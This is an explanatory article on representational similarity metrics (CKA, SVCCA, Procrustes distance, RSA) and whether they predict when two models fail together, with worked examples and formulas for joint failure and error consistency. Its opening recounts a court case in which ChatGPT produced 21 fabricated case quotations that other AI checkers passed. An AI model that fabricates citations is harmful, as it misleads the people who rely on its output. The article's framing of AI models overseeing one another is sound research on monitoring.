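# Representational similarity metrics as predictors of independent model failure

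## What independent failure means and how it is measured

Representational similarity metrics measure how similar two neural networks are internally. A researcher feeds both networks the same inputs, records their activations (the numbers their internal units produce), and computes how closely the two sets correspond. Researchers have used these metrics to study how networks learn, to trace the effects of width and depth, and to design ensembles, which are groups of models whose outputs are combined. Some also hope to use the metrics to predict whether two AI models will fail independently, so that each can catch the other's mistakes.

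Amir Mostafavi, a California lawyer, relied on AI models to catch one another's mistakes when he filed an appeal. According to FindLaw's text of the September 2025 ruling in *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.*, he drafted his briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, checked them for errors with other AI platforms, and filed them without reading the result. Of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated. One attributed a rule about repeated motions for summary judgment to *Schimmel v. Levin*, but the real decision contains no reference to summary judgment. The judges ordered him to pay $10,000.

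The judges did not say what each checker replied, so one checker may have raised a doubt that went unread. James Mixon, a managing attorney at the same court who wrote about the case in a personal capacity, thinks none did. In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* (2025), he names the checkers as Claude, Gemini and Grok, and argues that each received properly formatted citations and had no mechanism for detecting a fake. If he is right, the models did not need similar internal workings to fail together, because even very different networks will all pass a fake citation if none of them looks it up.

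### Layers, representations and readouts

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer turns a list of numbers into another list, which goes to the next layer. The list a layer produces for an input is that layer's *representation* of the input. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, arranges these lists in a table with one row for each input and one column for each unit in the layer. The *readout* is the part of the model that turns a representation into an output. In an image classifier, it is typically the last layer, which gives each possible label a score.

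To compare two models, a researcher gives both the same set of inputs, the *comparison inputs*, so that a given row belongs to the same picture or sentence in both tables. The columns do not match, because the order of the units is arbitrary and one layer may have more of them than the other, so subtracting one table from the other would be meaningless. Metrics such as CKA, SVCCA, Procrustes distance and RSA compare the tables without needing the columns to match. Outputs are easier to compare, because the score for "cat" means the same thing in both models.

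A similarity score compares two models' activations at a chosen layer on chosen inputs, but errors occur at the output. The score does not measure the computation between that layer and the output.

### The joint failure rate

Two models, A and B, are tested on a set of inputs with known right answers. A is wrong on a share p₁ of the inputs and B on a share p₂. The share on which both are wrong is their *joint failure rate*. The models fail independently on these inputs if the joint failure rate equals p₁ × p₂. Equivalently, knowing that A got an input wrong does not change the probability that B got it wrong too.

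Real pairs can depart from this in either direction, and the *error correlation*, written ρ, records by how much. Score each model 1 on an input it gets wrong and 0 on an input it gets right. The covariance of the two scores is the joint failure rate minus p₁p₂. A score that equals 1 with probability p has standard deviation √(p(1−p)), and a correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives the formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to pairs of models that judge the same claims:

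$$\text{joint failure rate} = p_1p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\,\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The joint failure rate cannot exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because every joint failure is also a failure of the better model.

Suppose model A errs on 10% of inputs and model B on 5%. If their errors are independent, both fail on 0.5% of inputs. An error correlation of ρ = 0.3 adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.218, or just under 2 percentage points, which brings the joint failure rate to about 2.5%. At worst, A also fails on every input that B gets wrong, and the rate is 5%. With the same two accuracies, the joint failure rate is therefore ten times as high in the worst case as under independence. Out of 10,000 inputs, A gets 1,000 wrong. B gets 950 of those right if the errors are independent, about 750 at ρ = 0.3, and 500 in the worst case.

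That worst case corresponds to a ρ of about 0.69. A ρ of 1 would require the two models to be wrong on exactly the same inputs, which is impossible when one is wrong twice as often as the other. A ρ of 0.3 between these two models is therefore more than 40% of the maximum possible value.

The formula has two terms, and a low ρ reduces only one of them. If we replace B with a model C whose errors are independent of A's but which is wrong 30% of the time, A and C fail together on 3% of inputs, which is more than A and B did at ρ = 0.3. Choosing a checker for its diversity alone can therefore increase shared failures.

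Independence also depends on the inputs. Suppose A and B never err on the easy half of the inputs, while on the hard half A errs 20% of the time and B 10%, independently of each other. The overall error rates are still 10% and 5%. But both models are wrong on 2% of the hard half, and so on 1% of all inputs, which is twice the 0.5% expected if their errors were independent across the whole set. The excess arises only because the same inputs are hard for both models. A positive ρ therefore shows that the errors are correlated, but the correlation may come from how difficulty varies across the test inputs.

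### Error consistency

Much of the research on shared mistakes uses a different measure. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) studied whether image classifiers and people find the same individual pictures difficult. Raw agreement, meaning how often two observers are both right or both wrong, is a poor guide to this when both observers are accurate. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of inputs, an example that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also use in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They are both wrong on another 1%, so they agree 82% of the time even though their errors are unrelated. At 50% accuracy, they would agree 50% of the time.

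Geirhos and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies, then

$$\text{expected agreement} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

and *error consistency* is a version of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

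A score of 0 means that the models' errors overlap as much as they would if they were independent, and 1 means that the models are right and wrong on the same inputs. Geirhos and colleagues tested image networks and people on altered images, such as silhouettes and line drawings, and found that the networks were more consistent with each other than people were with each other.

For models A and B the three ways of counting give very different impressions:

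| | Joint failure rate | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.5% | 86% | 0 |
| ρ = 0.3 | 2.5% | 90% | 0.28 |
| B's errors all among A's | 5% | 95% | 0.64 |

Raw agreement changes by nine points while the joint failure rate grows tenfold. A reader who saw only the middle column would consider all of these pairs about equally safe or about equally risky.

κ and ρ are close relatives. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a comparison of vision models with people, includes a short derivation showing that κ is a rescaled covariance. For two models it is twice the covariance of their errors divided by one minus the expected agreement. It follows that κ and ρ always have the same sign and reach zero together, and when the two accuracies are equal they are the same number.

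κ is harder to interpret when the models' accuracies differ. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) examines its limits. When two models are equally accurate, a κ of 0.3 is what you would see if one model copied the other's result, right or wrong, on 30% of inputs and responded independently on the rest. A difference in accuracy caps κ below 1, which is why the last row of the table stops at 0.64. If exactly one model is perfect, κ is zero regardless of the other's accuracy, and if both are perfect, κ is undefined (0/0).

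Estimates of κ are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true κ of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval still spanned about 0.2 at 400 trials, and it was wider for observers near perfect accuracy. Estimates are noisy because accurate models rarely fail together. On 400 questions, A and B would fail together about twice if their errors were independent and about ten times at ρ = 0.3. The evidence for or against independence therefore comes from a handful of questions, and more accurate models need a larger test.

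### Wrong together and wrong in the same way

ρ, κ and the joint failure rate all ignore what the wrong answers were. For a true-or-false claim this makes no difference, because there is only one way to be wrong. On a question with four options there are three, and two models that both miss it may still disagree. Goel and colleagues object to error consistency on this ground, since it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. (Their illustration, a pair of models that are always wrong, does not quite work: expected agreement is then 1 as well, and κ is again 0/0.)

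The quantity that matters depends on how people use the two models. An operator who sends every disagreement to a human reviewer misses only the cases where both models give the *same* wrong answer. If an operator can check each answer, for example by running a program to see if it works, and needs only one correct answer, the operator fails whenever both models are wrong, even if their answers differ.

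*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. On four-option questions, models choosing at random among the wrong options would match a third of the time. Across 71 language models on the Helm leaderboard, a public collection of test results, pairs matched about 60% of the time on average. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, pairs matched 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% expected by chance. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

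The one-third baseline slightly overstates shared error because it assumes that every wrong option is equally tempting. In practice, some wrong options are more plausible than others, and some models favour a particular position in the list when unsure. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) lists such position preferences among the reasons models can agree without being right, and uses a stricter baseline that preserves how often each model gives each answer. In an exploratory check, GPT models and the two smaller of three Claude models still chose the same wrong answers more often than that baseline predicts.

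Models can fail on the same question without giving the same wrong answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 language models took a test of more than 12,000 questions, most with ten options, and every model got 160 of the same questions wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on only one of those questions, and 36 did on six more. Six of these seven questions turned out to have a faulty answer key or more than one correct option, so near-unanimous agreement on a "wrong" answer in this test usually indicated a flawed question.

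### The question and three answers to it

Measuring any of these quantities requires labeled examples, and many of them when the models are accurate, because errors are rare. Comparing two models' representations requires no labels, so if the comparison could predict ρ, κ, the joint failure rate or the share of identical wrong answers, it could warn of shared failures where nobody can check the outputs. To be useful, the prediction would need to improve on what the two models' accuracies already imply, since these alone determine p₁p₂ and the upper limit on the joint failure rate.

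Researchers have taken three main approaches to whether similar representations predict shared failure. Kim and colleagues suggest that the similarity other groups have found between language models' representations may explain why the models make matching errors. Klabunde and colleagues point out that similar-looking representations can yield different outputs and that similar outputs can result from different representations. Goel and colleagues compare the outputs themselves, which are easier to interpret and are available even when developers keep a model's internals private.

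## How CKA, SVCCA, Procrustes distance and RSA compare two models

### Why units have no one-to-one match

The order of a layer's units is arbitrary because swapping two of them, along with their connections, does not change what the network computes. A researcher could search the other model for each unit's counterpart, but a unit may have no single counterpart because networks often spread information over many units. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) found this in a small image classifier. Keeping 20 directions, each a weighted mix of a layer's units, preserved more of the classifier's accuracy than keeping 100 individual units chosen to match those directions.

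It helps to picture a layer with two units as a flat map with two axes, and a layer with 500 units as a space with 500 axes. Each comparison input is a point in that space, and all the inputs together form a cloud of points. Two clouds can have different coordinates and still be equivalent for practical purposes, for instance if one is a rotated copy of the other. A metric *ignores* a transformation if applying it to either cloud leaves the score unchanged. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues covers these main candidates:

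| Transformation | Effect on the cloud | Distances between inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | Swaps the axes | Unchanged |
| Rotation or reflection | Turns or mirrors it | Unchanged |
| Shift | Moves it as a whole | Unchanged |
| Uniform scaling | Enlarges or shrinks it | All change by the same factor |
| Invertible linear transformation | Can stretch or shear it, but never flattens it | Can change unevenly |

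Reordering neurons is a special case of rotation and reflection, which are special cases of invertible linear transformations. All four metrics ignore reordering, but their designers disagree mainly about whether a metric should ignore stretching. A metric will score equivalent models as different if it ignores too little, or give a perfect score to models that differ in ways that matter if it ignores too much.

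A small example shows how much this choice affects the result. Two models each have a layer with two units, and a researcher gives both the same four inputs:

| Input | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| b | (1, −1) | (3, −1) |
| c | (−1, 1) | (−3, 1) |
| d | (−1, −1) | (−3, −1) |

Model X places the inputs at the corners of a square, and model Y places them at the corners of a rectangle three times as wide as it is tall. The layouts differ only by a stretch along one axis, but the four metrics' scores for this pair range from 0.56 to 1.00.

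### RSA

RSA comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) because researchers who wanted to test computer models against brain recordings could not tell which model unit corresponded to which recording channel. RSA avoids this problem by comparing each system's responses to different inputs, which produces a table with a row and a column for every input. Tables from a brain and a network therefore have the same layout, however many neurons or units they have. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014) that such a table captures which distinctions between inputs a system emphasises and which it plays down.

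The calculation has two steps. For every pair of inputs, the researcher computes the distance between their representations, once in each model. With n inputs there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 inputs give 499,500 distances per model. The researcher then correlates the two lists of distances:

$$\text{RSA}(X,Y) = \text{corr}(d_X, d_Y)$$

Here d_X and d_Y are the lists of distances from models X and Y. In the example there are six pairs of inputs:

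| Pairs | Distance in X | Distance in Y |
|---|---|---|
| a–b and c–d (vertical sides) | 2 | 2 |
| a–c and b–d (horizontal sides) | 2 | 6 |
| a–d and b–c (diagonals) | 2.83 | 6.32 |

The Pearson correlation between these two columns is only 0.56, because it depends on how the distances vary around their average. The diagonals are longest in both models, but the horizontal sides are the same length as the vertical sides in model X and much longer than them in model Y.

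RSA is a family of metrics, because the user chooses both the distance and the correlation. With straight-line (Euclidean) distances and a Pearson correlation, rotation, reflection, shifts and uniform scaling do not change the score. Kriegeskorte and colleagues instead measured how dissimilar two inputs were by the correlation between their activation patterns, and compared the resulting tables by Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the entries. Klabunde and colleagues note that rotations can change the score in this original version. It also cannot be computed for model X, where input a has the same activation in both units and so has no pattern to correlate. Keeping the Euclidean distances and changing only the final step to a Spearman correlation raises the score from 0.56 to 0.87, because the two models rank the distances in compatible orders apart from ties.

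### SVCCA

Raghu and colleagues wanted a metric that ignores invertible linear transformations and is fast enough to compare every layer with every other layer throughout training. The argument for ignoring these transformations is that they need not change what the network computes. The next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights, so if someone stretched the activations and shrank the weights to compensate, that layer would receive the same totals and the network would produce the same outputs.

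SVCCA begins with a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Users typically keep enough directions to account for 99% of the variance and discard the rest, because Raghu and colleagues found that many low-variance directions are mostly noise. In one 512-unit layer, the first 25 directions SVCCA found gave almost the same accuracy as the whole layer.

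Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) comes next. It looks for one weighted mix of X's remaining directions and one of Y's whose values correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs, and records that correlation as ρ₁. It then looks for the best pair of mixes uncorrelated with those already found, records ρ₂, and continues until the smaller representation has no directions left. SVCCA's score is the average:

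$$\text{SVCCA}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\rho_i$$

where m is the number of directions in the smaller of the two reduced representations. These ρ's are correlations between activations, and are unrelated to the error correlation ρ.

In the example, the 99% cut keeps both directions in each model, since the horizontal direction accounts for only 90% of the variance in Y. The horizontal coordinate of Y is three times that of X for every input, and multiplying a variable by three doesn't change its correlations, so the correlation between the two is exactly 1. The vertical coordinates are identical, so their correlation is also 1, and the score is 1.00.

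The 99% cut makes SVCCA slightly different from CCA. If model Y placed its inputs at (±10, ±1), the horizontal direction would account for 100/101 of its variance, just over 99%, so the first step would delete the vertical direction. The remaining direction would still correlate perfectly with its match in X, and because m would now be 1, SVCCA would still return 1.00, even though one of the two distinctions in model X had dropped out of the comparison. A stretch can also lower the score by changing which directions the cut keeps, so SVCCA is invariant to a stretch only if the cut keeps the same directions.

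### CKA

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that a similarity metric should not ignore stretches, partly on the basis of a short theorem. Suppose a layer has at least as many units as there are comparison inputs, and no input's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. Then some invertible linear transformation turns this layer's table of activations into that of any other layer with the same width and the same property. A metric that ignores all such transformations must give both layers the same score against any third layer, whatever either has learned. CCA is therefore useless for comparing layers of 2,000 units on 1,000 test images. Some image networks even have layers with more units than there are images in their whole training set. SVCCA's first step reduces the number of directions, which may avoid the exact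 limit. But Kornblith and colleagues tried a range of cutoffs for that step on a small image network, and none revealed which layers corresponded.

They also disputed the premise that stretching a representation makes no difference. The next layer of a finished network can compensate for a stretch, but stretching affects training because gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns fastest along the directions with the most variance. Networks trained from different random starting weights also tend to develop similar high-variance directions, which suggests that the relative size of the directions carries information. A metric that ignores stretches gives two networks that match only in their highest-variance directions the same score as two that match only in their lowest-variance directions.

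CKA keeps this information. The researcher first centres each table of activations by subtracting each unit's average over the inputs. For each model, the researcher then builds a table of dot products: for every pair of inputs, multiply their activations unit by unit and add up the results. A large positive entry means that the model represents the two inputs similarly, and a negative entry means that they lie on opposite sides of the centre. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is written out as one long list. If X and Y now stand for the centred tables of activations, with a row for each input, linear CKA is

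$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add them up", and ‖·‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The left form compares two tables of similarities between inputs. The right form is equal to it, but adds up the squared covariance between every unit of X and every unit of Y. CKA therefore measures how much the units vary together without matching each unit of X to a unit of Y.

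In the example, the dot products of input a with inputs a, b, c and d are 2, 0, 0 and −2 in model X, and 10, 8, −8 and −10 in model Y. The other three rows contain the same numbers in a different order. Multiplying the matching entries in each row and adding the results gives 2 × 10 + 0 + 0 + 2 × 10 = 40, for a total of 160 over the four rows. The norms are √32 and √1312, and their product is 204.9, so the score is 160/204.9, or 0.78. The mismatch is in the middle entries, because input a is equally unrelated to b and c in model X but close to b and opposite to c in model Y.

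Kornblith and colleagues also rewrote CKA in a form that shows its relationship to CCA:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lambda_X^i\,\lambda_Y^j\,\langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

Each λ is the total variation along one direction of a cloud, and each u describes how the inputs are arranged along that direction. If every λ were equal, the formula would give the average squared canonical correlation, multiplied by a constant that depends on the layers' widths. CKA is therefore a version of CCA that gives more weight to high-variance directions. In the example, the λ's are 4 and 4 for model X and 36 and 4 for model Y, and the horizontal direction contributes 144 of the 160 in the numerator.

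CKA ignores rotation, reflection, shifts and uniform scaling. The linear version compares inputs using the dot product, while other versions use a different measure of similarity, or kernel. The most common alternative is the RBF kernel, which falls towards zero as two inputs move apart and so gives more weight to small distances. Kornblith and colleagues found that it gave similar results to the linear version in most of their experiments.

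"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" compared the metrics on ten copies of a ten-layer image network, each trained from different random starting weights. The test assumed that a good metric should rate each layer of one copy as most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time. SVCCA did so 9.9% or 15.1% of the time, depending on whether the correlations or their squares were averaged. The gap was much smaller in a translation model built on the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. There, SVCCA picked the right layer 76% to 91% of the time and linear CKA 74% to 96%, depending on where in the layer the activations were recorded. The large advantage that made CKA popular therefore comes from one kind of image network.

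### How RSA and CKA are related

RSA compares tables of distances and CKA compares tables of dot products, but either table can be computed from the other. The squared distance between the representations of two inputs equals the sum of each one's dot product with itself, minus twice their dot product with each other. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) uses this to show that RSA and linear CKA give identical scores if RSA uses squared Euclidean distances, centres each table so that its rows and columns sum to zero, and compares the tables by their cosine similarity.

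In the example, the squared distances from input a to a, b, c and d are 0, 4, 4 and 8 in model X. Every row and column of the distance table averages 4, so centring subtracts 4 from each entry. This leaves −4, 0, 0 and 4, which is −2 times the dot products 2, 0, 0 and −2. In model Y the squared distances are 0, 4, 36 and 40, the average is 20, and centring leaves −20, −16, 16 and 20, again −2 times the dot products. Because the factor of −2 is in both tables, it cancels in the cosine, and the score is 0.78.

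Other versions of RSA give the same two models quite different scores:

| Distance | How the tables are compared | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Pearson correlation | 0.56 |
| Squared Euclidean | Pearson correlation | 0.59 |
| Squared Euclidean | Cosine after centring (linear CKA) | 0.78 |
| Euclidean | Spearman correlation | 0.87 |
| Squared Euclidean | Cosine without centring | 0.91 |

An RSA score means little unless readers know which version of RSA produced it. The score in the last row is high partly because distances are never negative, so two tables of distances always have something in common. Williams gives the example of three points on a plane, for which CKA can fall to 0 but the uncentred cosine cannot fall below 1/3. He leaves open whether researchers should always centre their tables.

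### Procrustes and shape distances

Procrustes distance is the most direct of the four metrics. The researcher rotates or reflects one cloud until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures the mismatch that remains. For two centred tables of the same width, the squared distance is

$$d^2(X,Y) = \min_{Q}\|XQ - Y\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

where Q ranges over all rotations and reflections. The last term, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, which measure how strongly the two clouds vary together along their best-aligned directions. A standard matrix calculation gives the best Q directly, with no trial and error. If one layer is narrower, the researcher can pad its table with columns of zeros, which adds axes without moving any points.

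In the example, no rotation reduces the distance because the two layouts are already aligned. Each of the four inputs in model Y lies 2 units to the side of its position in model X, so the squared distance is 4 × 2² = 16. The formula gives the same result. The squared norms are 8 and 40 and the singular values are 12 and 4, so the squared distance is 8 + 40 − 2 × (12 + 4) = 16.

This raw distance depends on overall scale. To remove that dependence, researchers usually divide each table by its norm first. The squared distance then runs from 0 to 2 and equals 2 − 2s, where

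$$s = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}$$

is a similarity between 0 and 1. For the two models, s is 16/√320, or 0.89, and the squared distance is 0.21. After this normalisation, Procrustes distance ignores the same transformations as linear CKA: rotation, reflection, shifts and uniform scaling.

Procrustes distance is older than deep learning, and Kornblith and colleagues mention it only in an appendix. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) revived it in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* because the newer metrics failed simple checks. They removed directions from a layer's representation in BERT, an early language model, starting with those of lowest variance. A metric should detect the loss once it begins to matter, and they set the threshold at the typical distance between two networks that differ only in their random starting weights. The CKA distance passed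 that threshold only after they had removed 97% of the directions. By then the accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the representation to judge whether film reviews were positive, had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance passed the threshold after they had removed about 85% of the directions, when the probe's accuracy was 70%.

A weighted form of CCA responded sooner, at about 55%, but it was too sensitive to random differences in starting weights. By this measure, the seventh layer of one network was closer to every other layer of the same network than to the seventh layer of a network with different starting weights. Procrustes distance fell between the two in sensitivity, and Ding and colleagues argue that researchers had overlooked it in favour of newer methods.

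*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) uses Procrustes distance for a different reason. The distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if models A and B are both close to model C, they cannot be far from each other. Sorting a large pool of models into groups relies on this property, which common similarity scores do not guarantee. When Williams and colleagues used 1 − s as a distance between image networks, about 10% of 100,000 randomly chosen pairs violated the inequality. Using the angle whose cosine is s as the distance fixes this. For the two models in the example, this *angular shape distance* is about 27 degrees, on a scale where identical shapes are 0 degrees apart and completely unrelated ones are 90.

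The same framework connects Procrustes distance to CCA. Before rotating, the researcher can partly or fully equalize each cloud's variance across directions. Without this step, the result is the angular shape distance, which counts stretches in full. Full equalization makes the distance ignore stretches, and the cosine of the angle is then the average canonical correlation. Partial equalization counts stretches in part.

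Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) place most metrics in two families. CCA and shape distances are based on finding an explicit mapping between the units of two models, while RSA and CKA compare relations between inputs. The division is not sharp, because one member of the second family, the normalised Bures similarity, is the cosine of the angular shape distance, as Klabunde and colleagues point out.

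### Why the scores differ

Because the directions of models X and Y already line up, three of the four scores reduce to a comparison between two pairs of numbers. The spreads in the two directions are (1, 1) for model X and (3, 1) for model Y. Procrustes similarity is the cosine of the angle between these pairs, 4/√20 = 0.89. CKA uses variances, which are squared spreads, so it compares (1, 1) with (9, 1) and gives a cosine of 10/√164 = 0.78. CCA first sets every spread to 1, so it compares (1, 1) with (1, 1) and gives 1.00. Procrustes similarity lies between the other two because it leaves the stretch unchanged, while CKA squares it and CCA removes it. RSA can't be reduced to this kind of comparison, and its score is lowest here because subtracting the average distance removes much of what the two lists have in common.

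Changing the width of model Y shows what happens to the scores as the stretch grows:

| Position of inputs in Y | SVCCA | Procrustes similarity | Linear CKA | RSA (Pearson, Euclidean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (±1, ±1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (±3, ±1) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| (±10, ±1) | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

However far we stretch model Y, its Procrustes and CKA scores never fall below 0.71, because the horizontal direction still matches and accounts for half the variance in X. By then the vertical distinction in Y is tiny relative to the horizontal one, so a CKA of 0.7 can mean that one model has almost lost one of the two distinctions that the other makes. The same pair of models can have a Procrustes similarity of 0.89 and a CKA of 0.78, so scores from different metrics do not share a scale. The scores also don't show whether the models behave alike, since a readout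 that gave Y's horizontal unit a third of the weight given to X's would produce exactly the same outputs from both.

### Neighbour overlap

Neighbour overlap discards most of the geometry and keeps only which inputs lie near which. For each input, the researcher lists its k nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many appear on both lists:

$$\text{overlap}_k(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X^k(i)\cap N_Y^k(i)|}{k}$$

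where N_X^k(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in model X. The score runs from 0 to 1. Klabunde and colleagues describe a variant that divides by the number of different inputs on the two lists combined. If each list has ten entries and five are on both, the overlap is 0.5 but the variant gives 5/15, or 0.33. With the usual cosine measure of closeness, both versions ignore rotation, reflection and uniform scaling. They also ignore any other change that leaves the lists intact, including large movements among inputs that are far apart.

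The user must choose k, and the choice can decide the result. With k = 2 in the four-input example, input a has neighbours b and c in both models, and the other inputs' neighbours also match, so the overlap is 1.00. With k = 1, input a's nearest neighbour is b in model Y, but b and c are equally close in model X, so the score depends on how the software breaks ties.

Huh and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2024 by restricting CKA to pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. The result is the same as ordinary CKA when k, the number of neighbours considered for each input, is large enough to include every pair. *RL's Razor* (2025), which deals with how much models forget during further training, gives the formula.

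### From a grid of layers to one number

Each of these metrics compares one layer with another. To compare two whole models, a researcher has to decide which layers to use and how to combine the results. With language models, the researcher must first decide how to represent each text, because each layer produces a separate list of activations for every token (a word or part of a word). Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, use the activations at the last token of each text. Averaging over all the tokens is also common.

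Potter and colleagues compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other, which produces a grid of CKA scores. Here is an invented grid for two models with three layers each:

| | B, layer 1 | B, layer 2 | B, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A, layer 1** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **A, layer 2** | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| **A, layer 3** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The grid can be summarised by averaging all nine cells, which gives 0.46, but most cells compare layers at different depths, which usually have different functions. So even a model compared with itself scores below 1. In Potter and colleagues' study of 23 language models, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 0.92 against itself.

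Their alternative is to find each layer's best match in the other model and average those matches, taking A's layers and B's layers in turn:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{l_A}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,\text{CKA}_{ij} + \frac{1}{l_B}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\,\text{CKA}_{ij}\right)$$

where l_A and l_B are the numbers of layers. In the invented grid, the best matches for A's layers are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and those for B's layers are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, so the result is 0.65. Identical models now score exactly 1. The least similar pair in the study, the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, scored 0.11 by the plain average and 0.29 by best matches.

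A researcher could also take the highest cell in the grid, here 0.9, but this shows only whether the two models have any layer in common. It can be misleading when that layer is an early one. Kornblith and colleagues found that image networks trained on different datasets had similar early layers and dissimilar later ones, so a high maximum may reflect only the basic processing that most image networks share.

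The last option is to skip the grid and compare one layer from each model. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, uses the final hidden layer by default. That layer feeds the readout, so little computation remains between it and the output. In the invented grid, comparing the two final hidden layers gives 0.30. The same two models therefore score 0.30, 0.46, 0.65 or 0.90 on the same metric and inputs, depending only on how the researcher handles the layers, so layer selection is itself a source of error.

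## The case that similar insides warn of shared failure

### The argument from shared encoding

If no connection bypasses a layer, the network's output depends on the input only through that layer's representation. Two inputs with the same representation must then get the same output, so if their correct answers differ, the network gets at least one wrong. If the representations differ only slightly, later layers can separate the inputs only by amplifying that small difference. Two models that blur the same distinctions should therefore struggle with the same inputs.

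Suppose an image model encodes 100 photographs, 80 of huskies and 20 of wolves, almost identically. Its readout does best by labelling them all "husky", which gets the 20 wolves wrong. A second model that also encodes them almost identically, and learned from the same labels, makes the same 20 errors. If the two models had the same accuracy but independent errors, they would both fail on only about four photographs.

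Whether models that blur the same inputs also make the same errors depends on their readouts. With 50 huskies and 50 wolves, neither label is the better guess, so one readout might settle on "husky" and the other on "wolf". The models would then never fail together, even though they blur exactly the same photographs. The argument therefore needs a reason to expect both readouts to choose the same label, which is usually shared training. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which several readouts share one frozen representation, the same labels and the same training objective. Training can push these readouts towards similar decisions even though their weights start out different. The paper proposes adding a training signal that encourages the readouts to disagree on unfamiliar inputs, which could not work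 if a shared representation fully determined the outputs.

The argument also assumes that a similarity score reflects which inputs a model fails to distinguish. It may not, because CKA can stay above 0.7 when one model has almost lost a distinction that the other makes.

The argument is most convincing on a toy dataset by Shah and colleagues, which Yunis (2026) describes and builds on in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. Each training image joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph. A 0 always comes with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to give the right label. Every network that Shah and colleagues trained used the digit and ignored the photograph, and neither larger networks nor ensembles helped. Swapping the digits but not the photographs makes such networks wrong on nearly every image, all in the same way. Yunis then trained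 networks in rounds, blocking each new one from using the weight directions that had mattered most in earlier rounds. Later networks came to rely on the photograph. Swapping the photographs caused them to make errors on more than 60% of images, though it had barely affected the first network.

### Why models might encode inputs alike

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, and even on different kinds of input are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. It gives several reasons to expect this convergence.

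Their main reason is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Each new task or training example rules out some candidates, so few remain for models trained on something close to the whole internet. This argument shows that the options narrow, but more than one could remain. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) offers theoretical support, arguing that convergence can occur when the tasks together cover the data's underlying structure.

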